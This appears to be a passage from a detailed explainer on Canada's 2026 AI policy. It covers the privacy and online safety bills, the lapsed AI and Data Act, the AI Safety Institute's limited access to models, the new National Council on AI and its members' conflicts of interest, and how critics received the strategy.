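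A better argument for the merger is that privacy and online safety overlap. If a chatbot company stores children's conversations about self-harm, one regulator might tell it to keep them so investigators can check its crisis measures, while another might tell it to delete them. A single body could settle this internally. But it would also oversee age checks, which collect personal data for safety, and it might be too lenient about a privacy risk that its own safety rules created.

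Parliament could keep the merger and address much of the objection to it by requiring both houses to approve the privacy commissioner's appointment and any dismissal. OpenMedia also asked for a more independent commission in its testimony on Bill C-34 (Schuler, in *OpenMedia to CHPC*). That bill creates the commission, so it may be MPs' best chance to make the change.

### When could the new laws take effect?

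A bill has to pass three readings in the House of Commons. The first is a formality. At second reading, MPs debate and vote on the general idea, and a committee then hears witnesses and amends the text. The whole House can make further changes at the report stage, before the final vote at third reading. The Senate follows a similar process, and if it changes anything, the Commons has to agree. Royal assent then turns the bill into law.

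Bill C-34 has reached a Commons committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting the week of 16 November. Bill C-36 apparently still needs its second-reading vote and must then pass all later stages. If the parliamentary session ends before the bills pass, they lapse unless they are revived in the next session. An election would end them altogether.

Royal assent wouldn't bring the privacy rules into force. Under Bill C-36, several things have to happen in order:

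1. Bill C-34 receives royal assent.
2. Cabinet brings into force the section that creates the commission.
3. Cabinet gives the commission its privacy role.
4. Cabinet brings the privacy rules into force, on that day or later.

If Bill C-34 failed, the privacy rules in Bill C-36 could not take effect even if Parliament had passed them, because Bill C-36 provides no other way to start them. A dispute over teenagers' social media accounts could therefore delay a bank customer's right to an explanation. Parliament could prevent this by letting the Privacy Commissioner enforce the new rules until the commission exists.

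Geist estimates that the privacy law will take effect in about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). That is plausible, given that the European Union gave companies two years to prepare for its main privacy law, passed in 2016. If Bill C-36 passed in late 2027 and companies got the same two years, the rules would start at the end of 2029. The government also has to set up a new regulator. Rules on surveillance pricing aren't expected before 2028, and they would come later if they have to wait for the rest of the law.

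The government has good reasons not to rush, since small retailers need time to find out what data they hold and the regulator needs staff to answer their questions. But the bill lets cabinet bring provisions into force on different days. Once the commission exists, cabinet could start with the ban on deceptive consent and the protections for children's data, and leave more complicated duties such as risk assessments until later.

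A 2030 start would also weaken ISED's argument that trust leads to adoption. Nearly 40 per cent of businesses would have to be using AI by 2030 to stay on course for the 2034 target, so most of the growth in adoption since 2025 that the law was supposed to encourage would have to happen before it took effect.

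## How do the plans differ from the lapsed AI and Data Act, and who oversees AI safety?

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) would have required companies to check certain AI systems, including the general-purpose models behind chatbots, for possible harm before selling or using them. The current plans regulate how companies handle personal data and run social media and chatbots, and leave most other uses of AI to existing laws. Outside a few fields such as medical devices, no federal body can require a company to submit an AI system for safety testing before release. The Canadian AI Safety Institute does research and some testing, but it needs a company's permission to examine its models.

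### What would AIDA have required?

The government introduced AIDA on 16 June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have replaced the privacy law. AIDA would have covered private companies but not federal departments, and its main duties would have applied to "high-impact" systems. A company responsible for such a system would have had to identify the risks of harm and biased output, reduce them, check that its measures worked, publish a plain-language description of the system and tell the minister if the system caused serious harm.

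The AI and Data Act defined harm as physical or psychological harm to a person, damage to a person's property, or economic loss, according to the text in Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023). It defined biased output as output that treats someone worse, without justification, on a ground that human rights law prohibits, such as age, sex or race. Both definitions are about individuals, so they would have been hard to apply to fake news that misled a whole province without hurting anyone in particular.

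The bill didn't specify which systems were high-impact. The law firm Blakes called them "yet-to-be-defined" when the bill came out. Elizabeth May, the Green Party leader, complained in a debate recorded by openparliament.ca that the bill left the criteria to regulations that didn't exist.

An AI and Data Commissioner inside ISED would have helped the industry minister enforce the law. A company that breached its duties could have faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of its global revenue, whichever was greater. The maximum would have been $25 million or 5 per cent for the worst offences, such as knowingly releasing a system that was likely to cause serious harm and later caused it.

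#### The 2023 rewrite

In November 2023, François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, sent MPs a long set of amendments. The guide that ISED (2023) attached lists seven kinds of high-impact use:

- hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal;
- deciding who gets a service, what it costs them and who gets it first;
- using biometric data, such as faces or voices, to identify people or judge their behaviour or state of mind;
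- choosing or removing what people see online;
- health care and emergency services, except medical devices, which Health Canada already reviews before sale;
- decisions by courts and tribunals;
- police work.

Cabinet could have changed the list by regulation.

The amendments also covered general-purpose systems, which the original bill had left out. That gap became obvious when ChatGPT came out five months after the bill. Before releasing such a system, a developer would have had to assess the harm it could foreseeably cause, test its safeguards and have a qualified outsider check that the developer had followed the rules. The system's operator would have had to monitor it for serious harm after release.

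The commissioner would have gained the power to enter a company's premises, copy data and test its systems, but only the minister could have ordered a company to fix a problem.

### Why did AIDA fail?

AIDA had determined critics in both civil society and industry. Tessono, McKelvey and colleagues, a group of civil society organisations and scholars, called it "fundamentally broken" and thought it put human rights at risk for the sake of "narrow industry interests". Ariel Laver of the law firm Fasken told Mach (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy*, that technology companies feared it would be even stricter than the European Union's AI Act.

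The original bill left so much to regulations that each side could reasonably fear the worst version, even though their complaints seem contradictory. Technology lawyer Brent Arnold explains in National Magazine's *Canada's AI strategy* that nobody could tell whether a company was complying until the government had written the regulations.

The government had also done little public consultation before tabling the bill, and the Assembly of First Nations objected to how it had been consulted. Others saw a conflict of interest in giving enforcement to ISED, the department that promotes the industry. The amendments reduced this conflict by moving investigations to the commissioner, but left the commissioner inside ISED.

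Bill C-27 lapsed because of delays. According to the law firm AHBL, the House of Commons completed second reading on 24 April 2023. MPs received the rewrite only that November, 17 months after the bill was introduced. A committee was still studying the bill when Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament in January 2025.

### Why won't Solomon bring it back?

Evan Solomon promised not to reintroduce AIDA. He is relying instead on four bills and a new regulator, which he calls a "very comprehensive way to gain trust" without unduly burdening companies (Osman, 2026, *Solomon says new laws will address Canada's AI trust deficit*).

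Two of the four are the privacy and online safety bills. Another would ban deepfakes in elections, and the last would make it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent.

Solomon has called for regulation that is "light, tight and right". Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told National Magazine that the government has managed only the "light" part. Max Jarvie, a lawyer at Davies, thinks Canada is making a deliberate trade-off by giving AI developers more freedom and dealing with harm after it happens.

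| | AIDA, as amended in 2023 | Privacy and online safety bills |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty? | A high-impact use, or a general-purpose system | Handling personal information, or running social media or a chatbot |
| Who must act? | Developers, sellers and operators of AI systems | Companies that use the data; social media and chatbot companies |
| Before or after harm? | Mostly before | Some risk assessments and safety plans before; otherwise after a complaint or investigation |
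| Who enforces? | A commissioner inside ISED, with orders from the minister | The Digital Safety Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $25 million or 5% of global revenue | Privacy: $25 million or 5%. Online safety: $20 million or 5% |
| Are frontier models covered? | Yes, as general-purpose systems | Only as chatbots, or when they use personal information |

The maximum penalties are almost the same, and the proposed commission would be more independent than a commissioner working inside ISED. The big loss is in what triggers a duty. Software that controls a chemical plant, for example, may use no personal information at all and isn't a chatbot, so neither bill would require anyone to test it. (AIDA's seven classes would have missed it too, but cabinet could have added an eighth.)

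Both approaches take time to put in place. AIDA would have needed about two years of work on regulations after it passed. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Osman that the new regulator will take at least 18 months to set up once the online safety bill becomes law.

### Could a hiring system still reject older applicants?

A 58-year-old accountant might apply for a job at a bank that screens applicants with software trained on records of past hires. Applicants are never asked their age, but the software gives lower scores for an early graduation date and a long career. It passes 30 of every 100 applicants under 40 to a recruiter, and 12 of every 100 over 55.

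Under the amended AIDA, the company that sells the software would have had to assess the risk of biased output before putting it on the market. A competent test would have compared the 30 with the 12. The bank would have had to keep a person overseeing the system, and the commissioner could have audited both companies. AIDA would have helped the accountant less, because it gave individuals no way to file a complaint or claim compensation.

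Under Bill C-36, he could ask the bank for the main factors behind the decision and have an employee review it. He might learn that "recency of training" counted against him. That sounds reasonable, and the explanation wouldn't reveal the 30 and the 12, because the pattern is visible only when someone compares many applicants.

Policy Options (2026) makes a similar point about surveillance pricing. A company can learn from other people's data what someone like you will pay, so a law about your personal information may not cover this practice. AIDA's class for decisions about the cost of services might have covered a hotel that did this, but perhaps not a shop selling goods.

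The accountant could still file a complaint under the Canadian Human Rights Act, which already forbids age discrimination by banks. But he would need some reason to suspect the software, and the bank may never have run the comparison that would prove the discrimination.

If he applied to a supermarket, he might not even get the explanation. PIPEDA covers job applicants only at federally regulated employers, such as banks, airlines and telephone companies, and Bill C-36 probably keeps that limit. Provincial rules vary. Since January 2026, Ontario employers with 25 or more staff have had to say in public job postings if they use AI to screen applicants, but they don't have to test the AI for bias.

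Parliament could close much of this gap without reviving AIDA by requiring federally regulated employers to test their screening software for bias each year and give the results to the Canadian Human Rights Commission. The provinces would have to pass similar rules for most other employers. New York City has required yearly bias audits of hiring software since 2023, although only for sex and race.

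### What can the Canadian AI Safety Institute do?

Solomon told senators in April 2026 that the government created the institute to understand AI's risks better and "to put real guardrails in place", according to the Senate of Canada record. The institute is set up to study those risks but not to put guardrails in place.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with $50 million over five years. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025) describes it as an office within the department that coordinates policy and international work, while other organisations do most of the research. CIFAR gives grants to academics, and the National Research Council, the federal research agency, runs projects the government chooses. ISED doesn't say how many people work at the institute itself.

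By the end of 2025, CIFAR's side had produced ten short-term grants and two longer projects. One of the longer projects deals with AI-generated evidence in court, and the other with models that work less well for speakers of minority dialects. The council had begun 13 projects on subjects such as spotting deepfakes and the risks of AI agents. The institute also signed a $1 million partnership with its British counterpart for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

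The institute's work includes testing AI models. It published results from joint tests with other countries in February 2025 and has contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to multilingual tests of models. Multilingual testing is a sensible specialty for Canada because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Farsi.

The strategy adds another $50 million, about 2 per cent of its new money, to track new risks, do more technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations" of AI models. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2026), written four days after the launch, calls these "transparency evaluations" instead. The strategy's wording suggests that the institute will publish its test results, while the note's wording suggests that it will grade companies on how open they are. The first reading fits better with a July 2026 post by the institute, which calls itself CAISI,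 about what information evaluators should share.

#### Getting access to models

No law lets the institute demand access to a model, inspect it or stop its release. The institute has a memorandum of understanding with Cohere to work together on safety research and testing. Its access to foreign companies' models has depended on events.

In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after exchanging disturbing messages with ChatGPT. Osman (2026) reports in *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* that OpenAI wrote to Solomon that, under its new guidelines, it would have told the police about the messages. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the RCMP, the national police. In March, the government announced that Solomon would ask the institute to examine OpenAI's model and advise him, according to The Canadian Press (2026).

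Solomon said in Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026) that by 10 April the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report. The protocols are probably the company's rules for handling dangerous conversations. Reading them could show whether staff must alert the police to a credible threat, but the institute would have to test the model or see a sample of real cases to find out how often the model fails to detect one.

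In June, Anthropic gave a different agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, access to Mythos, a model it had restricted because of its hacking ability (Reevely and Osman, 2026, *Anthropic gives Canada’s national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model*). The centre was a natural choice because it protects government networks. It can use Mythos to find weaknesses in Canadian systems, but that is a different job from judging whether the model is safe to release.

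The strategy promises to "proactively work" with frontier companies against cyber and national security threats. This work could be much more reliable if signed agreements gave the institute access to each new model some weeks before release. Companies might agree without a law, because the institute's language skills and outside experts could find problems their own staff had missed. But the companies could also stop cooperating whenever a test result embarrassed them.

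### Certification, standards and watermarks

The other measures are voluntary. ISED plans a Canada Trusted AI Certification program to help people recognise trustworthy products. A school board choosing between two tutoring apps probably has no staff to test them, but it could look for the label instead.

ISED hasn't said what a product must do to earn the label, who will test it, or what happens when the product changes. The label's value will depend on those details. A company can update its model every few weeks, so a certificate issued in March may not describe the product in use by June. The program could require retesting after major updates, or certify how a company manages risk instead of certifying each product. The second option is cheaper but would give the school board less information about the app.

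Standards could supply the tests. ISED will renew funding for the AI program at the Standards Council of Canada, which oversees the country's standards system. In 2025, Canada published what ISED calls the world's first standard on accessible and equitable AI. Such standards are usually voluntary, but the government could give companies a reason to follow them by buying only certified AI for its departments.

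ISED also promises to "work on" watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-made images, sound or text so that software can recognise them later. The amended AIDA would have gone further by requiring developers to make "best efforts" to ensure that people could identify AI-made content using free software. Even that wording allowed for the technology's limits. Editing a picture can damage its watermark, and people who run a model on their own computers may be able to turn watermarking off, so watermarks work better for labelling content from honest users than for catching fraud.

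The government's 2023 voluntary code of conduct also remains in place. Its 46 signatories, including Cohere and IBM, have promised to manage the risks of advanced generative AI, and there is now a guide to help smaller companies follow the code. The code resembles parts of AIDA, but companies face no penalty for breaking it.

#### Money in Budget 2026

NetNewsLedger reports that Budget 2026 includes funding for digital regulation and AI governance. The budget's safety chapter, *Chapter 5* (Government of Canada, 2026), mentions the safe and responsible use of AI as a goal. Its opening list of new measures includes safer online spaces but nothing specifically on testing AI models.

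Far more money is going into using technology than into the Safety Institute. The Canadian Shield Institute's *Did the budget forget the internet… again?* (Osborne, 2026) identifies the $1 billion fund for government technology projects as part of the budget's largest new digital package. The fund is 20 times what the strategy adds for the Safety Institute.

### Does Canada need a general AI law?

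Yoshua Bengio urged MPs in early 2024 to pass AIDA quickly, even though he thought it was imperfect. He and many other safety researchers worry that the most capable models could cause harm on a scale that no later fine, lawsuit or complaint to a regulator could undo, for example by helping someone design a biological weapon.

In the letter that came with the 2023 amendments, Champagne gave a more ordinary reason for acting early, which was that people's expectations of AI become hard to change once it is in use throughout society. This argument is stronger now because far more Canadian businesses use AI than when he wrote the letter. He also thought that uncertainty about the rules would drive investors away, while the present government worries more about the rules themselves.

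Civil society groups and unions care more about everyday decisions. *AI strategy includes few measures to head off harms, critics warn* (Osman, 2026) quotes CUPE president Mark Hancock's warning that without guardrails, "workers will be managed by algorithms no one can see or challenge". Arnold also argues that, for businesses, several laws on related subjects can be harder to follow than one law on AI.

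The case against rests on cost, speed and trade.

A small company may need lawyers and auditors to prove that a low-risk product is safe, and Laver doubts that a "middle power" can have the strictest rules and still keep its AI companies. AIDA would have allowed lighter measures for lower risks, and most firms that only use AI to write advertisements would have had no high-impact duties. But a ten-person startup selling hiring software would have had real costs before its first sale.

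Speed is a harder problem. The original AIDA was out of date within months, and Josh Tabish of the Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group, thinks good rules need time. Details written into a law age quickly, but if Parliament leaves them to regulations, companies can't tell what they will have to do. AIDA lost industry support because of that uncertainty. The seven classes came too late, but they were a decent compromise because they fixed the subjects in the law and left the technical tests to regulations.

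Regulating frontier models also carries a real trade risk, but that risk doesn't explain why the government would regulate a chatbot's conversation with a teenager and not the testing of the model behind it. The Trump administration has made American dominance in AI its priority, and Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Rules for frontier models would fall mainly on American companies, but so would the online safety bill, which the government introduced anyway.

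A narrow law would avoid many of these objections. It could require developers of the most capable models to give the Safety Institute access for testing before release, publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. California has required large frontier developers to publish such plans and report incidents since January 2026, so the extra cost in Canada would be small. The main risk is that a company would delay or withhold its newest model in Canada to avoid the test. Giving the institute a short deadline to finish testing, such as 30 days, would reduce that risk.

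### What about copyright?

Neither the strategy's legal promises nor its measures for artists deal with copyright. ISED lists the Copyright Act among the laws that already apply to AI, but the act doesn't specifically address whether a developer may copy a novel, a song or a news story without permission to train a model. Canadian news publishers sued OpenAI over this in November 2024, so the courts may answer the question before Parliament does.

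Organisations such as SOCAN, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, and the Writers' Union of Canada want developers to ask permission, pay for what they use and disclose which works they trained on. They oppose any new exception that would let developers copy works for training without a licence. Many AI companies want such an exception, arguing that a model learns patterns from millions of works and that nobody could negotiate with every owner.

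The strategy offers creators a $50 million Creative Technology Program to help them use AI "on their own terms". The program might help an illustrator try an AI animation tool. But if a developer had copied her drawings to build that tool, the program would not help her get paid, and she would probably have no way of knowing that they had been copied.

Disclosure is the easiest of the three requests to grant because it doesn't settle who owes money to whom. Without it, artists can hardly use whatever rights the courts decide they have. Payment is harder, partly because of the government's own investments. Publishers including the Toronto Star sued Cohere in February 2025 over its use of their articles. Once Ottawa owns part of Cohere, a law that makes AI companies pay for training data could lower the value of the government's shares.

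## What is the National Council on AI, and what can it do?

The Prime Minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence is a group of 13 people who advise the federal government on carrying out and revising AI for All. It can't spend money, make rules or give orders to departments, so its influence depends on whether Carney and his ministers take its advice. Most members come from research, finance and technology, and none holds a seat for workers, Indigenous peoples or community groups. Several run or invest in organisations that could gain from the strategy, but the government doesn't appear to have published any conflict-of-interest rules for them.

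### A direct line to the Prime Minister

Carney launched the council on 2 October 2026, four months after the strategy. Its job is to give "independent, practical advice", according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its advice covers subjects including business adoption, national champions, sovereign infrastructure, AI safety and the protection of democracy. Members can also suggest new AI missions like the one in health care.

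The council has the support of a small team in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of the government. Ministers and their departments stay accountable for decisions. If the council wanted to double the Compute Access Fund, for example, ministers would have to agree and Parliament would have to approve the money.

Access to the Prime Minister is most useful when departments disagree. Carney's office told The Canadian Press that he will "play an active role" in setting the agenda, especially where departments' responsibilities overlap (BNN Bloomberg, *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'*, 2026). For example, ISED and Shared Services Canada use different tests for whether a cloud provider is "sovereign". Neither can impose its test on the other, but Carney could ask both ministers to agree on one.

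His role also limits the council's independence. Members may be free to answer however they like, but if Carney chooses the questions, he could leave out awkward ones, such as whether Cohere is worth $1.6 billion of public money. It isn't clear whether members can add topics.

### Who are the members?

Most of the posts in this table come from *Federal government launches new national AI council* (Nichols, 2026) and *Prime Minister launches national council to advise government on AI transformation* (Dino, 2026).

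| Background | Member | Post | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Yoshua Bengio | Professor, Université de Montréal; founder of Mila and LawZero | Deep learning, AI safety |
| Research | Sanja Fidler | Associate professor, University of Toronto; founder of Veeda AI | Computer vision |
| Research | Gillian Hadfield | Professor, Johns Hopkins University | Law, AI governance |
| Research | Valérie Pisano | President and CEO, Mila | Research management |
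| Finance | Ajay Agrawal | Co-founder, Creative Destruction Lab and Intrepid Growth Partners | Economics, startups |
| Finance | John Graham | President and CEO, CPP Investments | Pension investment |
| Finance | Jordan Jacobs | Co-founder, Radical Ventures | Venture capital |
| Finance | Louis Vachon | Former head of National Bank of Canada | Banking |
| Business | Eric Lamarre | Special adviser, McKinsey | Consulting |
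| Business | Michelle Zatlyn | Co-founder, Cloudflare | Internet services |
| Government | Thomas Pitfield | Senator; Carney's former principal secretary | Politics |
| Government | Jody Thomas | Former national security adviser | Security |
| Government | Patrick Pichette (ex officio) | CEO, Digital Transformation Agency | Government technology |

"Ex officio" means that Pichette has his seat because of his job running a federal agency, so his successor there would presumably take it over. He and Pitfield also have some power of their own, since his agency could put the council's ideas into practice and Pitfield can vote on the strategy's bills when they reach the Senate.

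Only two members, Bengio and Hadfield, are known mainly for work on AI safety or governance, while six come from finance and business. Bengio's standing probably gives him more influence than one of 13 seats normally would, but he could still be outnumbered if safety and speed conflicted.

AI by All, a civil society campaign, sorted the council's members by sector in October. Its *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society* reports no clearly designated member from civil society or community organisations. The government's announcement also reserved no seats for Indigenous peoples, labour, disability communities or young people.

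The council also has few members who would use AI in ordinary businesses. No one on the list currently works in a hospital, on a farm or in a factory, although health, agriculture and manufacturing are priority sectors. The 60 per cent adoption target depends largely on very small firms, and a venture capitalist may not know why the owner of a dental office with four employees sees no use for AI.

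### Who could gain from the advice?

Jacobs has the clearest potential conflict of interest. His firm, Radical Ventures, has invested in Cohere, so a large federal investment in the company could make Radical's stake safer or more valuable.

Other members also have interests in the strategy:

- **Pisano** runs one of the three institutes that will share $130 million. BetaKit headlines that Nichols links to report that Mila was also negotiating new federal funding.
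- **Bengio** founded LawZero, which has $300 million in backing from Canada and Germany, according to another of those headlines.
- **Agrawal** co-founded a firm with a US$525 million AI fund, which could invest in the same companies as the government's Tech Growth Fund.
- **Fidler** has started an AI company that might later qualify for help with its computing costs.
- **Hadfield** is a part-time visiting researcher at Google and advised OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, Dino reports.
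- **Zatlyn** co-founded an American cloud company, which could lose business if Canada buys more from Canadian-owned providers.

None of this shows that anyone has acted improperly. In a country of Canada's size, few people understand the AI industry well and have no stake in it, and a council that excluded everyone with a stake would know much less. But the government calls the council's advice "independent", and readers can't judge that claim without knowing what the members own and who pays them.

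Canada's older AI council, the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, already has conflict-of-interest rules. Under ISED's *Terms of Reference of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence*, most members serve in a personal capacity and may not represent their employers. They may not use their positions for gain, and they must withdraw from discussions when necessary. Withdrawals are recorded in the minutes.

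If the National Council adopted those rules, Jacobs would leave the room when the others discussed Cohere. The rules would be harder to apply if Carney asked a broader question, such as whether to concentrate public money on a few national champions, because Jacobs, Agrawal, Pisano and Bengio could all have an interest in the answer. Excluding all four would remove much of the council's expertise, so it would make more sense to let them stay and to publish both their interests and the advice.

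Other basic facts about the council are missing too. By early December 2026, the government didn't appear to have announced:

- who chairs it;
- how long members serve, and whether they are paid;
- how often it meets;
- whether it will publish its advice.

Pitfield and Pichette presumably have to follow the ethics rules that come with their federal jobs. It is less clear which rules apply to the other eleven members.

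### How does it compare with earlier advisers?

The government created the Advisory Council in May 2019, according to The Wire Report's *ISED convenes AI advisory council* (2019). The council still exists, unlike the 2025 task force that helped prepare the strategy.

| | 2019 Advisory Council | 2025 task force | National Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Industry minister | AI minister | Prime Minister |
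| Members | 11 listed | 27 in October 2025 | 13 |
| Duration | Ongoing, with two-year terms | About a month to give advice | No end date announced |
| Support | ISED | ISED | Privy Council Office |
| Public record | Meeting summaries | Members' recommendations | None found by early December |
| Power to make decisions | None | None | None |

The National Council differs from the Advisory Council mainly in its audience. The Advisory Council's terms let it discuss almost everything the National Council will, including computing power, safety, jobs, democracy and national security. But ISED runs the Advisory Council's secretariat, can direct its work and must approve its reports before publication. Senior ISED officials chaired all five of its meetings in 2023. A council that works through one department will find it hard to criticise that department or to change what other departments do.

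#### What happened to the older council's advice?

The government followed some of the advice in ISED's *Meeting summaries*. In November 2023, council members called for more investment in AI safety research and discussed the need for sovereign computing power. The next year, the government proposed $2 billion for compute and opened the Canadian AI Safety Institute. But many other people wanted the same things, so the council may have made little difference.

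Its advice on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act had less effect. In February 2023, members asked whether the bill would cover harm to groups and the environment. ISED promised to consider it, but the bill's definition of harm remained limited to individuals. That April, members discussed campaigning publicly for Parliament to pass the bill quickly, but it lapsed less than two years later.

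Other ideas took years or have not been adopted. Members supported public awareness campaigns on AI in June 2023, but the national literacy initiative only started in September 2026. Some members also suggested taxing certain AI systems that replace people, which the government has not done.

The council seems to have been inactive when its advice could have mattered most. Its terms call for four to six meetings a year, but ISED posted no meeting summaries for the 19 months between November 2023 and June 2025, when MPs were studying the AI bill and the government was planning the Safety Institute. The latest summary is from June 2025, before the task force began its work. The council may have met without ISED posting a summary.

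The task force had a clearer result, since the government published a strategy within nine months of appointing it. Its members included Agrawal and Pichette. Nichols reports that Agrawal suggested ambitious "moonshot" projects. The strategy's AI missions are similar. Pichette wanted Canada to announce that it would become the world's cheapest provider of safe data centres. The government has encouraged data centres since then, but it seems to care more about Canadian control and local benefits than about offering the lowest price.

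#### Too many councils?

ISED says the National Council will "build on, rather than replace" the Advisory Council and a separate group on AI safety, which leaves three bodies advising on AI safety. ISED's *Member biographies* lists Bengio and Pisano as members of both the National Council and the older Advisory Council. Their shared membership should help the two councils avoid duplicating work, but it also means the government will get advice from some of the same people through both.

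The older council has two members with no counterpart on the new one. Natiea Vinson runs the First Nations Technology Council, and Rex Lee is the technology chief at Canadian Tire, a large retailer that uses AI. If ministers listen to the National Council instead, Vinson and Lee could lose influence even though they keep their seats.

### What do the critics want?

People were criticising the choice of who advises Ottawa on AI before the National Council existed. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, called the government's AI task force "skewed towards industry voices" in Darpan's *Experts say Ottawa’s new AI task force is skewed towards industry* (2025). Community organisations asked for a separate council, according to Future of Good's *Canada’s AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council*. But the task force did include the Canadian Union of Public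 Employees and the First Nations Technology Council. The National Council has nobody from either, so on this point it is less representative than the task force, which critics already considered too close to industry.

AI by All welcomes the new council but calls for permanent seats for civil society, labour, disability communities and young people, among others. It proposes a separate process for Indigenous peoples, designed with First Nations, Inuit and Métis governments. The distinction is sensible because one Indigenous member could give useful advice but couldn't speak for hundreds of governments.

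In the newsletter post *Canada*, Coleman (2026) goes further: "Put workers on the council or shut it down." Coleman also wants the government to publish every member's conflicts of interest. Publishing them would be much easier than closing the council and would answer one of the strongest objections to it.

The government doesn't seem to have replied publicly to AI by All. It could point out that it is setting up other councils for some of the missing groups. On 19 November, it named 12 people to advise on AI and culture, including people from the Directors Guild of Canada and the First Nations Information Governance Centre, according to Canadian Heritage's *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council* (2026). The labour advisory group that Solomon promised in May is meant to be permanent, but its membership was not yet final that month, according to BetaKit's *Canada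 to create AI and Labour Advisory Council, Solomon says*.

Separate councils allow more detailed discussion, and a film director may have little to add on power lines for data centres. But they don't give everyone equal access to Carney. A union leader on the labour council could advise Solomon on retraining while the National Council was advising Carney on how fast to push adoption. The pace of adoption could determine how many people need retraining.

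Adding members could slow the National Council down, and the Prime Minister's Office has said the government wants to "match the speed of AI". However, three more seats would bring the council to only 16 people, far fewer than the task force had. Those seats could go to a union, a community organisation and the owner of a small business outside technology.

### Has it done anything yet?

As of early December, there was no public sign that the National Council had met or given any advice. The culture council, by comparison, held its first meeting on the day the government announced its members.

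The National Council may well have met in private. Budget 2026 came out five weeks after the council's launch, and the new subsidy rates for computing power came three weeks after that. Members could have influenced either, but nobody outside the government can tell. A short summary of each meeting, listing the topics and anyone who withdrew from a discussion, would make this much clearer without revealing confidential advice to the Prime Minister.

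## How was the strategy received?

Critics of nearly every kind found AI for All short on detail, but they disagreed about what was missing. Business groups wanted a clearer plan for growing Canadian AI companies, while the NDP, the Bloc Québécois and civil society groups wanted stronger rules. Much of the warmest praise came from organisations that stood to gain from it. By December the government had done more to satisfy business than to satisfy its other critics. There appears to be no public poll showing whether the strategy changed Canadians' minds about AI.

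### What did the opposition parties say?

Melissa Lantsman, the Conservatives' deputy leader, called the strategy "very short on details", Global News reported. In a party statement, she said the 2017 strategy "hasn't delivered any results". That is too harsh, since the 2017 money was mainly for research and Canada's research is still strong. She also said the government can't tell Canadians how many jobs or what productivity gains the new spending will produce. The strategy forecasts 250,000 jobs and a 3 per cent rise in GDP but doesn't show how much of either would come from the new money. The Conservatives also want more sovereign computing and Canadian-owned technology, so they object more to the plan's execution than to its aims.

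The Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 045* (2026) records a hearing on 15 June at which MPs questioned Solomon. Raquel Dancho, a Conservative, asked why the strategy had no pillar or dedicated funding for cybersecurity, although AI makes attacks on power grids and other infrastructure easier. Solomon replied that the separate defence industrial strategy pays for that work. This may be true, but a small electricity company worried about hackers is unlikely to look for help in a defence plan.

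The NDP objects to the strategy's basic direction. Its leader, Avi Lewis, said the government might as well have called the plan "All in for AI" (NDP, 2026). He wants regulation before rapid adoption, as in forestry and banking, and a ban on surveillance pricing. He supports AI built with "small, contained datasets". Taken literally, that would leave little room for general-purpose chatbots, which learn from enormous amounts of text.

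Gabriel Ste-Marie of the Bloc Québécois told Solomon that the measures to promote AI were very interesting but that "there is nothing" on oversight. He asked whether a bill like the lapsed AI and Data Act would follow. Solomon listed the strategy's targets and the two new bills but didn't say whether one would. Ste-Marie also asked why the strategy ignores a possible international treaty on AI and common rules with Europe. Solomon cited technology alliances, which can help companies sell abroad without setting common rules.

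The Greens' clearest position is provincial and predates the strategy's launch. In May, BC Greens leader Emily Lowan called for a moratorium on new AI data centres (BC Greens, *Emily Lowan Calls for Moratorium on AI Data Centres*, 2026).

### Why did business disagree about adoption?

BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy draws mixed reviews from across tech ecosystem* reports reactions from founders, investors and academics. Almost all wanted clearer timelines, but they disagreed about the focus on adoption. Louis Têtu, executive chairman of the AI software company Coveo and a member of the government's task force, called the strategy "beyond my expectations". Daniel Wigdor, who runs AXL, a company that helps create AI startups, thinks the strategy will train Canadians to be "good customers of the American mega brands".

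Both men have a commercial interest in their answers, but Wigdor has identified a weakness in the 60 per cent target. A firm that subscribes to ChatGPT counts as much towards it as one that buys from Cohere. The first firm may still become more productive, so adoption could benefit most businesses while doing little for Canadian AI companies.

The Council of Canadian Innovators, which lobbies for Canadian technology companies, said the strategy lacked "a clear and focused plan" to help them compete globally, according to a round-up of reactions published by CKOM, a Saskatchewan radio station. In the same round-up, OpenAI, which could gain customers from the strategy, welcomed it. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, praised its support for open-source AI, which other people can use and adapt. Mozilla has long promoted open-source software, but Surman is right that a company that can run an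 open model itself depends less on any one supplier.

Two of the National AI Institutes were enthusiastic. Mila's *Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026) calls the plan a "decisive framework", and Vector Institute's *Vector welcomes Canada’s AI Strategy* (2026) says it brings together the ingredients Canada already has. Both institutes will share in the $130 million for turning research into businesses.

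Yoshua Bengio's support is more telling because he often warns about the dangers of AI, though he too has an interest, as the founder of Mila and LawZero. Solomon quoted him to MPs as saying that the strategy advocates technology that is "safe, ethical, trustworthy". But Bengio also urged Parliament to pass the AI and Data Act, and his praise for the new strategy's aims doesn't mean he thinks its safeguards are sufficient.

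### Did the experts hate it?

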